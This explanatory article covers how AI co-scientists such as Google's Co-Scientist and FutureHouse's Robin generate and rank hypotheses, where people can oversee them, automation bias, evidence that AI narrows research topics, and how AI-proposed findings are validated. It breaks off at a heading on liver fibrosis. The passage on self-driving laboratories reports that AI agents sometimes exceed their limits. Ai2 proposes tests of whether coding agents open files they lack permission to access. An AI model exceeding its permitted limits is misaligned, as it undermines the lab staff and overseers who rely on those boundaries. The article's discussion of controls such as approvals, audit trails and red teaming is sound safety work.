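# Oversight of AI co-scientists in biology, chemistry and materials research

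## What AI co-scientists do and where oversight can act

An AI co-scientist is an AI system that proposes research hypotheses or experiments and ranks them for scientists. Most consist of several cooperating agents, which are language models that use tools to plan and take steps towards a goal. After a scientist describes a problem in ordinary language, the system searches the published literature, drafts possible explanations or treatments, criticises its drafts and returns a ranked list. People then decide which entries to test in a laboratory.

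The two systems at the centre of the debate are Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. *Nature* published papers on both on 19 May 2026. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) lists other systems, such as SciAgents, which works on materials, and the Virtual Lab, a team of agents that designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) later validated in experiments.

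Oversight means any arrangement through which people can steer, check or stop what an AI co-scientist contributes to research. It is needed because following a wrong proposal can waste months of a laboratory's work, and following a dangerous one could hurt the people who carry it out or people far away.

### Chatbots, predictors and robots

A chatbot can also suggest hypotheses, and Co-Scientist runs on Gemini, the family of language models behind Google's own chatbot. Co-Scientist differs in the system built around the model. A chatbot usually replies within seconds or minutes, whereas a Co-Scientist run may take several hours, according to Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data.

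AlphaFold is a specialised Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. A laboratory can compare its prediction with a measured structure. Co-Scientist accepts almost any question that a scientist can write down, and it can call AlphaFold as a tool. Google DeepMind was testing this combination with selected collaborators in May 2026. Scientists more broadly seem to divide work between general and specialised models in a similar way. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 million Gemini interactions, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. It found that scientists used language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, data and classifications within a discipline.

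In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. An AI co-scientist in the strict sense proposes work but does not carry it out. Many writers use the term more loosely. *OpenAI4S* (2026), for example, includes systems that run chemistry on robotic platforms. The names are also easy to confuse, since *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) discusses Coscientist, a chemistry system that connects a language model to laboratory tools and is unrelated to Google's AI co-scientist.

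The boundary between proposing experiments and running them is also moving. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Google's Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin solid films from gases. A person who carries out a plan by hand will normally read it first. Automation can remove that reading, but the result still needs to be checked. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* treats proposing, executing and validating (testing a proposal against reality) as separate responsibilities. Its example is ChemAgents, a robotic chemistry system that completed seven prescribed tasks. This showed that the system could carry out the steps, but did not independently confirm the products.

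### One research goal inside Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., preprint 2025; *Nature*, 2026) explains the system with a running example. A scientist wants a new hypothesis about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The suspected cause is a chemical change, phosphorylation, in the nuclear pore complex, the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell. The scientist can state the goal in a sentence or attach hundreds of papers.

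Co-Scientist converts the text into a research plan configuration, which is a structured set of preferences, constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. A Supervisor agent then queues tasks and divides computing time among six specialised agents. In the published study, all of them ran on Gemini 2.0 models, with different instructions for each role.

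The Generation agent searches the web for papers, summarises them and drafts the first hypotheses. One technique it uses is simulated debate, in which the model plays several experts who criticise a draft over multiple turns. It also looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to interesting results if true.

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review without search, which discards drafts with obvious flaws and includes a preliminary safety check. The remaining drafts get a full review with a literature search. In a deeper check, the agent breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, evaluates each one separately, and judges whether a false one is fatal to the hypothesis or repairable. Another review looks for published observations that the hypothesis would explain better than existing accounts do, though it found nothing important for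 the ALS hypothesis. Search makes a large difference to the agent's novelty scores. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it ideas that were already published, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

Next comes the tournament, which the Ranking agent runs by comparing hypotheses in pairs and giving them Elo ratings. Elo is a method from chess that gives every competitor a number, and the gap between two numbers yields the chance that one competitor beats the other. After each match the winner gains points and the loser drops some, more of them if the result was a surprise. On the usual chess scale, a competitor with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

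$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Co-Scientist gives each new hypothesis an Elo rating of 1200. On the scale used in chess, a hypothesis rated 1400 should beat a new one about three times in four.

A language model decides which hypothesis wins each match. It compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns, which reduces the influence of the order in which it receives them. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single comparison to save computing time. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can remove duplicates and match similar ones against each other.

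The Evolution agent tries to improve the top-ranked hypotheses. It may combine two of them, simplify one so that a laboratory can test it more easily, or deliberately explore a different direction. It never overwrites an existing hypothesis, and each new version must earn its own ranking in the tournament.

The Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms from the reviews and debates and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. For example, if nine in ten reviews of a candidate ALS drug note that it may not pass from the blood into the brain, the feedback is meant to make every later review address the problem. This improves the system without retraining the underlying model. At the end, the agent writes a research overview with suggested experiments, which it can format as a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health, and suggests human experts the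 scientist might consult.

The same kind of model that wrote the entries also ranks them for the scientist. Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings rose as the system used more computing time, but Gottweis and colleagues caution that these ratings are automatic and have no independent ground truth. The human evidence is thin. On 11 research goals, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, when ranking at random would give 2.5. It also scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The system's ranking matters a good deal because a busy scientist will mostly read the top of the list.

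Robin does similar work and also analyses the laboratory data. In the version that *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes, the user supplies the name of a disease. Robin uses two literature agents, Crow for short summaries and Falcon for long reports, to propose ten disease mechanisms, a laboratory test for each, and then 30 candidate drugs. A language model compares the candidates in pairs (every pair when there are 25 or fewer candidates, otherwise a random 300 pairs), and a statistical model related to Elo turns the wins into a ranking. Scientists do the experiment and upload the measurements. A third agent, Finch, writes and runs the analysis code. Because Finch's choices vary between attempts, Robin can launch ten independent analyses and look for a consensus. The findings then shape the next round of candidates. Overseers have to check Robin's data analysis as well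 as its ideas, because for the most promising drug Finch found a 7.5-fold effect and a human analysis found a 1.75-fold one.

### Who has access

Google has opened Co-Scientist in stages and chooses who can use it. On the day the *Nature* papers appeared, Google DeepMind announced that individual researchers would get access over the following weeks through Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool on the Google Labs site. Researchers apply through an interest form, but admission is not guaranteed. Admitted users can have up to three standard runs and one advanced run in progress at a time.

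Companies and public laboratories have a separate version. By May 2026 Google was previewing it with organisations including the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories. The National Laboratories' preview was part of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* now presents the system as one of the agents in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for organisations. By November 2026 Google was merging its early science experiments into one shared workbench. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes the workbench as built around provenance (a record of where each claim comes from) and collaboration between laboratories.

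Ghareeb and colleagues promised to put Robin's code in a public repository. In the published experiments, Robin called commercial language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Once other people have the code, its developer has fewer ways to watch a run or withdraw access than Google has with a service on its own computers, and more of the control passes to the companies that supply the models.

### Stakes and checking in the three fields

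Dual-use research has a good purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. A study of how a crop disease spreads between fields helps farmers contain it, but might also help someone ruin a harvest. Biosafety means preventing accidents with biological materials, for instance by working in a ventilated cabinet that filters the air around a culture. Biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse of biological materials or knowledge, for instance by locking a freezer and recording who takes which sample. Software that only writes proposals doesn't handle materials itself, so it affects biosafety through the work it recommends and biosecurity through the knowledge it provides.

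Biology has the highest stakes of the three fields, because some biological agents can multiply and spread beyond the building after an accident. Its results are also the hardest to check, because living cells vary and a result in one kind of cell may not hold in another, let alone in a patient. Gottweis and colleagues found that one drug candidate was 175 times as potent in one leukaemia cell line as in another.

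Chemicals can poison, burn or explode, but they do not reproduce, so the quantity in the flask limits the damage. Even a small quantity of the most toxic substances can do serious harm. Standard instruments can often show within hours or days whether a reaction produced the intended molecule. Finding out whether the molecule works as a medicine takes longer because it requires biological testing.

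In materials science, the danger more often comes from the gases, solvents and furnaces than from the finished solid. A first check can be quick. Schmidgall and colleagues report that growth recipes from the AI system produced three single-layer semiconductors on the first attempt. Fuller confirmation takes longer. The film from the semi-automated reactor had the expected layers, but confirming its atomic structure required further experiments, and someone has to age a material to learn whether it lasts for years in a device.

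Google's own testing covers these fields unevenly. Google (2026) offers its science experiments to chemists and physicists, among others, but notes in the intended-use policy that life scientists have done the most thorough validation so far. A chemist who uses Hypothesis Generation may find the answers easier to check, but has less of a track record to rely on.

### Five points of intervention

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that both development teams insist a scientist will always be in the loop. The phrase does not specify which scientist, when, or with what power to refuse. Someone can intervene at five points between an idea and a published result, and different people hold that power at each point.

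| Point | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Research goal | Laboratory | Write, narrow or drop the goal |
| | Funder | Grant or refuse money, and attach conditions |
| | Developer | Choose the users and block some goals |
| Proposed hypothesis | Developer | Set the criteria and filters that the agents apply |
| | Laboratory | Correct, reject or add hypotheses |
| Choice of experiment | Laboratory | Decide what to test, with its safety committee where the work requires one |
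| | Funder | Limit the budget or the kind of work |
| Physical work | Laboratory | Supervise staff and stop unsafe work |
| | Supplier | Refuse to sell materials |
| | Government | Set safety rules, inspect and penalise |
| Publication | Journal | Refuse a paper or ask for changes |
| | Laboratory and funder | Hold back sensitive details |
| | Government | Restrict some information by law |

A developer that hosts its own system can act when a user submits a research goal, before the system generates any hypotheses, and Google DeepMind has built classifiers to flag unethical goals. The user's institution sees much less. Google Cloud writes one log entry for each successful Co-Scientist run, if the customer has already turned logging on. The entry identifies the user and gives the run's start time, its duration and the amount of text that the system handled. Google Cloud does not list the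 research goal among the recorded details, so a safety officer with only this log would have to ask the user what the run was for.

Both the developer's choices and the scientist's judgement affect what happens to hypotheses once they are generated. The scientist can submit reviews, refine the goal or enter a competing idea in the tournament. Hypothesis Generation shows users the full ranking and sorts proposals into "High Potential" and "Non-Viable". Users can therefore look through the rejected proposals, although the labels give them little reason to if they are in a hurry.

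People have the most control over the choice of experiment. In the leukaemia study, oncologists received the 30 top-ranked drug candidates and picked five for the first tests. An expert spent less than an hour writing the goal, and the final review and selection took about three hours. Robin's users tested the top five candidates but replaced a material that Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads, because beads were available. Decisions like these depend on expertise that the software's developer does not supply, and on someone having a few hours to make them.

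The developer of a system that only makes proposals can do little to oversee the physical work except through its contract. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, forbade customers to use Co-Scientist in ways that broke biosafety or other research law, and made them solely responsible for testing its output. But Google cannot observe the lab work. Suppliers and inspectors are better placed because they deal with materials and premises. A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse an order whether a person or a program had the idea, so its check also covers users of systems with no safeguards. The US government is in an unusual position because it funds research, writes safety rules and, through the National Laboratories, has been trying out Co-Scientist itself.

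Oversight at publication cannot prevent a laboratory accident, but it can still keep dangerous details from spreading. Journals hold most of the formal power at this stage. Google also had some under the 2025 preview terms, which required customers to get its written agreement before publishing work based on Co-Scientist. Google only asks individual users of Hypothesis Generation to cite the *Nature* paper, and it recommends a sentence for the methods section that discloses the use of the tool. These users can also make a whole report public through a link, without an editor or reviewer seeing the proposals first.

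## Human control over what gets researched

A "scientist in the loop" may set the research goal, choose among the ranked proposals, approve physical steps or interpret the results, but someone who does one of these may have no control over the others. A technician may be able to stop a robot at any moment, for example, without having had any say in why the laboratory is running it. Robin's users name the disease, pick the drug candidates and run the experiment, but its Finch agent does much of the interpretation.

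So far, people have mostly chosen the research goals and done the physical work themselves. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) looked at prominent cases in which a laboratory confirmed an AI system's proposal, including those of Co-Scientist and Robin. In every case, people had selected the problem and carried out the experiments.

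The roadmap defines three levels of autonomy. A "tool" does well-defined tasks under supervision, an "analyst" works within boundaries that people set, and a "scientist" formulates hypotheses by itself. AI co-scientists fit these levels poorly, because they propose hypotheses like a "scientist" while people still do the lab work. It is more useful to consider each power separately, such as proposing hypotheses or running experiments, than to assign the whole system one level.

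Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, favors nearly the reverse of Robin's division of work. Cong told the biotechnology magazine GEN that scientists should frame objectives, set constraints, govern risks and interpret results while AI handles the execution.

### Whether choosing from a ranked list amounts to control

The argument that scientists keep control when they choose from an AI system's list of research options has three premises: the scientist understands the options, has time to weigh them, and could have reached options that the system left out. If all three hold, the list is a convenience. If they fail, the scientist can still reject the options but can only choose from what the system proposed.

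A scientist can understand what a hypothesis says and still miss what is wrong with it. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research* warns Harvard researchers that fluent output invites over-trust. Psychologists call the wider problem automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output and discounting information that contradicts it. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable attitude to AI. Annotation is much simpler than judging a hypothesis about a disease, so the size of the effect may differ. But rejecting a hypothesis properly also takes extra effort, because someone has to read the papers behind it.

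Expertise helps scientists judge the hypotheses an AI co-scientist proposes. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, tried its AutoDiscovery system with researchers at the US health provider Providence. Ai2 reports that some hypotheses looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context, and that the system became much more useful once the researchers supplied that context. Scientists are therefore best able to judge hypotheses in their own field and least able to judge those that borrow from a field they do not know, which are also some of the most attractive hypotheses a co-scientist can offer.

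The evidence on how much time scientists spend assessing AI output is mixed. The oncologists who reviewed Co-Scientist's leukaemia candidates spent about six minutes on each. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that participants asked ChatGPT for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise, which suggests that they direct their attention sensibly. They may also have checked answers elsewhere, which the chat record would not show. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45% of the 251 participants who answered a survey said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so the pressure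 to choose quickly is likely to increase.

Ranking AI suggestions adds another difficulty because people tend to anchor on the first one they see. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 researchers judged AI ideas derived from their own recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Automated evaluators, including language models used as judges, agreed only weakly with these experts. A scientist who reads only the top of an automatically ranked list may therefore miss the ideas an expert would have ranked highest.

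The experts had biases too, favouring ideas that resembled their own and valuing the probability that an idea was true over its novelty. The researchers trained a model on the experts' ratings, and it predicted human judgements up to 27% better than leading models did. Using such a model to rank proposals would bring the ranking closer to expert opinion, but it might also place unfamiliar ideas lower.

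Human control over research depends partly on whether the scientist could have reached the options that the system left out. Evans found that language models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow "hivemind" of similar ideas. Reasoning models explored more widely, but no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (the idea that a suspected effect does not exist), which people do more freely. Asking a second AI system may not fill the gap. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics, probably because the models learned from much the same text. The same cause could also lead models to omit the same ideas, though the finding concerns only errors.

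Scientists often arrive with their own ideas. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI study, scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had in about 36% of messages about ideas, brought a specific question in another 35%, and asked it to propose research questions in about 23%. Liao and colleagues found that requests for research questions were common when scientists were exploring directions, the stage at which an omission does the most damage.

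A laboratory head who picks among students' project ideas does not lose control of the laboratory. The students can defend their ideas in person, different students overlook different things, and the head has usually spent years coming up with projects. Choosing from an AI-ranked list can also amount to control under similar conditions, but a hurried scientist who takes the top few entries has something closer to a veto.

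Laboratories could test whether their scientists show anchoring or automation bias when they use a co-scientist. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a suitable design for computational pathology, in which specialists estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. A systematic shift towards the AI's figure is anchoring, and a new error after the advice is a sign of automation bias. Scientists could similarly write down their own candidates before opening a co-scientist's report, and later count how many they kept.

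### What 17 scientists want to keep in human hands

In November 2026 Ai2 published interviews with 17 scientists about agents in research. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* describes them as natural, applied and social scientists from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that all were in the United States and that Ai2 called the study exploratory. The interviews therefore show what some scientists worry about but are weak evidence of how common each worry is. Ai2 also develops research agents, so it has an interest in what scientists will accept.

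Ai2 grouped participants' answers into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several participants already checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors and tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had omitted, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. Finished answers include very little of this information, so Ai2 called for records of agents' actions and detailed controls over data access.

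The safeguards participants wanted depended on the work. They wanted stronger protection for sensitive data about people in studies. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but thought using AI on a colleague's unpublished paper was unfair or a breach of confidence. A political scientist, however, worried that safeguards limiting what AI systems can discuss might obstruct research into political violence or human rights abuses.

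Researchers disagreed about which tasks people should keep for themselves. One biologist declined to use AI for research ideas, while an anthropologist was happy to automate routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills that they hoped to teach later. Such choices can affect whether scientists will still be able to pursue options that an AI system leaves out. Automating a familiar procedure may simply save an experienced researcher time, but a trainee who automates it may never learn to do it.

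Based on these concerns, Ai2 proposes tests for agents. One would check whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence, and another whether a coding agent opens files it doesn't have permission to access. Scientists would help define the standards.

### Evidence that AI narrows research topics

A laboratory can control its own choices and still end up studying what everyone else studies. The most prominent evidence that this is happening comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model flagged 310,957 of these (0.75%) as using AI. Against expert labels, it had an F1-score (a combined measure of false alarms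 and misses) of 0.875, where 1 is perfect.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each title and abstract into a point $p_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of $n$ papers they found the centre $c$ and measured the distance to the farthest paper:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{knowledge extent} = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

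The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Extent could be a fragile measure because it depends on the single farthest paper, but a second measure, entropy, also showed that AI papers were concentrated on fewer problems. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

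Individual scientists have good reason to adopt AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. The availability of data is the most likely cause of the narrowing. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, original impact or funding priority. According to *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026), the research team describes a feedback loop in which popular problems attract large datasets, the datasets attract AI, and the resulting advances attract more scientists. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri told Zhao that the findings should set off "loud alarm bells".

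Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", but they compared AI papers with other papers. AI papers make up 0.75% of the total, so the range of topics across science as a whole need not have shrunk by anything like that amount. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect and that they miss AI use that a paper does not mention. Most of their data also predates large language models and concerns methods such as image classifiers. Their analysis of generative AI is preliminary.

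*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) covered 227 million works, used a different method to identify AI use, and also found that AI-based research was more concentrated in a few topics. Evans, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, analysed 39 million papers and found that the range of ideas narrowed and null claims fell sharply after ChatGPT's release.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found no such break in topic diversity after 2022. They measured diversity by how much vocabulary randomly paired papers shared, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it had been falling since well before 2022. The health and life sciences seemed to show a sharp decline after 2022, but most of it disappeared once the researchers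 removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and contributor roles. Journals had standardised their formats, which made papers look more alike.

These results are mostly compatible. Bekkerman and colleagues looked at all papers together, so a small, concentrated group of AI papers could easily fail to show up in their averages. Standard phrases are also unlikely to explain the *Nature* result, because that analysis used only titles and abstracts. The conflict with Evans over what happened after ChatGPT is harder to resolve. On present evidence, research that uses AI as a method is narrower than other research, but it is unclear whether language models have narrowed science overall. None of these studies looks at AI co-scientists separately.

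Still, there are reasons to expect the same pull from co-scientists. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant quoted by 许, warns that using AI for ideas may concentrate research on the same popular topics. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. According to the summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the main finding is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and less on the problems they call hardest.

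### The reply that AI can connect distant fields

A system that draws on both biology and materials science might find links that specialists would miss. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) describes tools that translate jargon between disciplines during a literature search. Other tools map which researchers work near which concepts, and can favour combinations that few people are in a position to spot. Someone chooses whether to favour such combinations, and that choice partly determines whether the system broadens or narrows research.

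The best evidence for broadening comes from AlphaFold. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used its 2021 release of predicted protein structures as a natural experiment. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before the release rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. Early drug development has not yet shown a similar increase. The rise in basic research fits the data explanation in the *Nature* paper well, since AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin suggested a similar remedy to Zhao, building larger datasets in fields that have made little use of AI.

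AI's effect on what scientists choose to research may also depend on how capable it is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) discusses economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between existing pieces of knowledge. In these models, moderately capable AI makes familiar territory easier to work in, so scientists do more incremental research. AI encourages them to explore only when its capability exceeds a threshold. The models do not show whether current systems have passed that threshold.

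In *The Thrill of Surprise*, Evans's research group at the University of Chicago wants developers to tune AI to look for surprise. Ai2's experience at Providence suggests that such a system would also produce many surprising but nonsensical results, and would need experts with time to sort through them.

### Controls for self-driving laboratories

When software can also run the experiment, people no longer have to carry out the physical steps, so human approval of those steps has to be built in. The July 2026 roadmap by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues focuses on the point where a digital design becomes a physical action. It calls for human approval and screening at that point, a reliable way for people to override the system, and an audit trail. Screening there is still largely voluntary.

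Under the roadmap's proposals, if an agent planned to heat a sample beyond the range it had used before, software would first check the plan against physical limits that the agent cannot override. A person would then approve or refuse the step. The agent's permission could expire after that one action, so it would not keep broad access to the equipment. For an action with serious consequences, the laboratory would also check measurements that the agent does not control, because an agent can reason correctly from wrong information.

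The audit trail would record the plan, the agent's use of tools, the versions of the data and models, the human approvals and the outcome of any evaluation. This record can show that somebody approved a step, which may help settle legal responsibility after an accident, but not that the person read the plan carefully. Human override works only if someone notices the problem in time, and automated laboratories are useful partly because they can run unattended overnight.

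Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want screening at the digital-physical boundary within the roadmap's first year, and shared rules for identifying agents across institutions in the second. They have not yet built prototypes of the governance mechanisms. Eren and Perez would add outside reviewers, like the committees that already review biosafety and research on people. These reviewers would let an autonomous system operate only with human override, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make its safeguards fail), a staged introduction and audit logs.

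### Where fewer approvals may be enough

Requiring a signature for every step would remove much of the benefit of automation and might not make anyone safer. A person who has approved 200 harmless temperature changes is unlikely to read the next one closely. This automation bias is a reason to ask for fewer approvals and save them for decisions that deserve attention.

Cong draws an analogy to self-driving cars, which crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment, according to figures in GEN. Cong thinks people should set the destination but need not always drive. He recommends telling an agent that any action outside the written protocol needs human approval. Scientists would then approve a protocol once and let routine work proceed within it. But an instruction to a language model is a weak barrier by itself, and AI systems sometimes exceed their limits, according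 to the interview, so the laboratory's control software should also enforce the boundary.

The car comparison also depends on a long record of driving on public roads, and laboratory agents have no similar record yet. The roadmap sensibly recommends matching an agent's autonomy to the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and increasing it only as auditable evidence of the agent's reliability accumulates. Early autonomy makes sense for varying the growth temperature of a well-understood film, with small quantities and inside known limits, but not for work with a living pathogen, even if each experiment is cheap.

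Someone still has to decide which experiments count as low-risk, and to revisit that decision when the work changes direction. A budget for the whole series is also useful, because a thousand cheap experiments can cost more than one expensive one. The Kempner Institute advises more careful review as agents become more autonomous. This can be reconciled with Cong's position if laboratories require fewer signatures during routine runs and spend the time they save reviewing the protocol beforehand and the results afterwards.

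## Checking whether an AI-proposed finding is true

Reviewing results helps only if the reviewer knows which claim they support. Reports that an AI system has found a treatment usually combine four claims: the proposal is plausible, it is new, a first experiment confirmed it, and it is useful in practice. One of these can be false when the others are true, so each needs its own kind of evidence. Aspirin for headaches, for example, is plausible, confirmed and useful, but not new.

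| Claim | Evidence for a drug | Evidence for a material |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Specialists compare the mechanism with the published literature | A calculation predicts that the compound will not fall apart |
| New | Search of papers, patents and trial registers | Search of crystal databases, including near-identical structures |
| Confirmed in a first experiment | Test on cells with proper controls, then a repeat elsewhere | Someone makes the compound and measures its structure |
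| Useful in practice | Animal studies, then clinical trials | Measured properties, then long tests in a device |

For a drug, the last two rows are far apart. A cell test shows that a substance does something in a dish, at a concentration the experimenter picked. An animal study shows whether it reaches the right tissue and what damage it does. Clinical trials start with a small group of people, mostly to learn about safety and dose, and end with a large comparison against a placebo or the existing treatment. The US trade association BIO calculated in 2021 that about 8% of the drug programmes entering human trials in the previous decade would reach approval, and about 5% in cancer. Repurposing an existing drug, as Co-Scientist and Robin mostly tried to do, avoids some of the safety testing, but trials are still needed to show whether the drug works for the new disease.

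A positive first experiment can also be a fluke. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposals that are true, $s$ the chance that the experiment detects a true one, and $f$ the chance that it wrongly passes a false one. The probability that a proposal with a positive result is true is then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that one proposal in ten is true, and that the experiment detects 80% of true proposals and passes 5% of false ones. A proposal that tests positive then has a 64% chance of being true. If a second laboratory repeats the test independently and also gets a positive result, the chance rises to about 97%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why a repeat is worthwhile, and why each positive result is less trustworthy when a system produces more proposals of lower quality.

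### What expert ratings can establish

Asking experts is the usual way to check plausibility, but it is not very reliable. When Ghareeb and colleagues showed experts the same pairs of Robin's drug proposals more than once, the experts picked the same winner 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Robin's language-model judge picked the same winner 88% of the time, but that doesn't show its choices were accurate, since a judge that always picked the longer report would score 100%. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten, more than double what random selection would give. Some of that agreement was built in, because another model had written the judge's instructions from the experts' comparisons.

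Co-Scientist's expert ratings are weaker evidence than its top ranking suggests. Its average rank of 2.36 over 11 research goals corresponds to a total of 26. Ranking four systems at random would give each an average total of 27.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the difference of 1.5 could easily be due to chance. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was small. The experts also judged the ideas on paper, and nobody has checked whether the ones they rated highly did better in a laboratory.

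### The leukaemia drugs

Co-Scientist's best-known laboratory test was a search for drugs developed for other purposes that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Oncologists picked five drugs from the top 30, and three were active in vitro, meaning in tests on cells outside a living body. The researchers then tested three more drugs, and one was clearly active. Gottweis and colleagues report that some candidates inhibited the cancer cells at concentrations that doctors could use in patients. Some pairs of drugs also worked better together than their separate effects would predict.

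Three out of five sounds like a 60% success rate, but five drugs are too few to estimate one. The exact 95% interval, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from the lowest underlying rate $p_L$ to the highest rate $p_U$ that the result does not rule out. At $p_L$, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. At $p_U$, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

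$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p_L^{\,k} (1-p_L)^{5-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{5}{k} p_U^{\,k} (1-p_U)^{5-k} = 0.025$$

For the first round, three successes in five give an interval of about 15% to 95%, so the result is compatible with a system whose suggestions usually fail or almost always work. For the second round, one success in three gives an interval of about 1% to 91%. Pooling the rounds gives four successes in eight and an interval of 16% to 84%, but pooling is doubtful because the rounds were separate selections.

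The interval also assumes that the five drugs were a random sample of Co-Scientist's suggestions, but oncologists picked them. The result therefore measures the system and the oncologists together. The oncologists passed over 25 other candidates, and they may have contributed most of the success by rejecting weak ones, though they may also have rejected good ones.

A comparison group would have helped a lot, because many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish and the oncologists could presumably have named five promising ones without any AI. If 30% of such drugs were active, at least three out of five would be active about 16% of the time. A fairer test would mix the system's choices with drugs that oncologists chose without AI and drugs picked at random from the same collection, without telling the laboratory staff which were which.

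A cancer laboratory might not care about the success rate, because it wanted a lead and got several after paying for eight drug tests. That is a good reason to use the system despite the weak statistics, which count only against the stronger claim that Co-Scientist is good at choosing drugs.

Nobody has shown that any of these drugs helps patients with leukaemia, and the developers do not claim otherwise. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* notes that they call the experiments an initial biological validation step, and Nature Asia reports their view that the treatments need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. One candidate's potency varied greatly between cell lines, and patients' tumours vary too, so researchers running a later trial might need to identify which patients could benefit before they could tell whether the drug works.

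### Liver fibrosis, and a small comparison with a human expert

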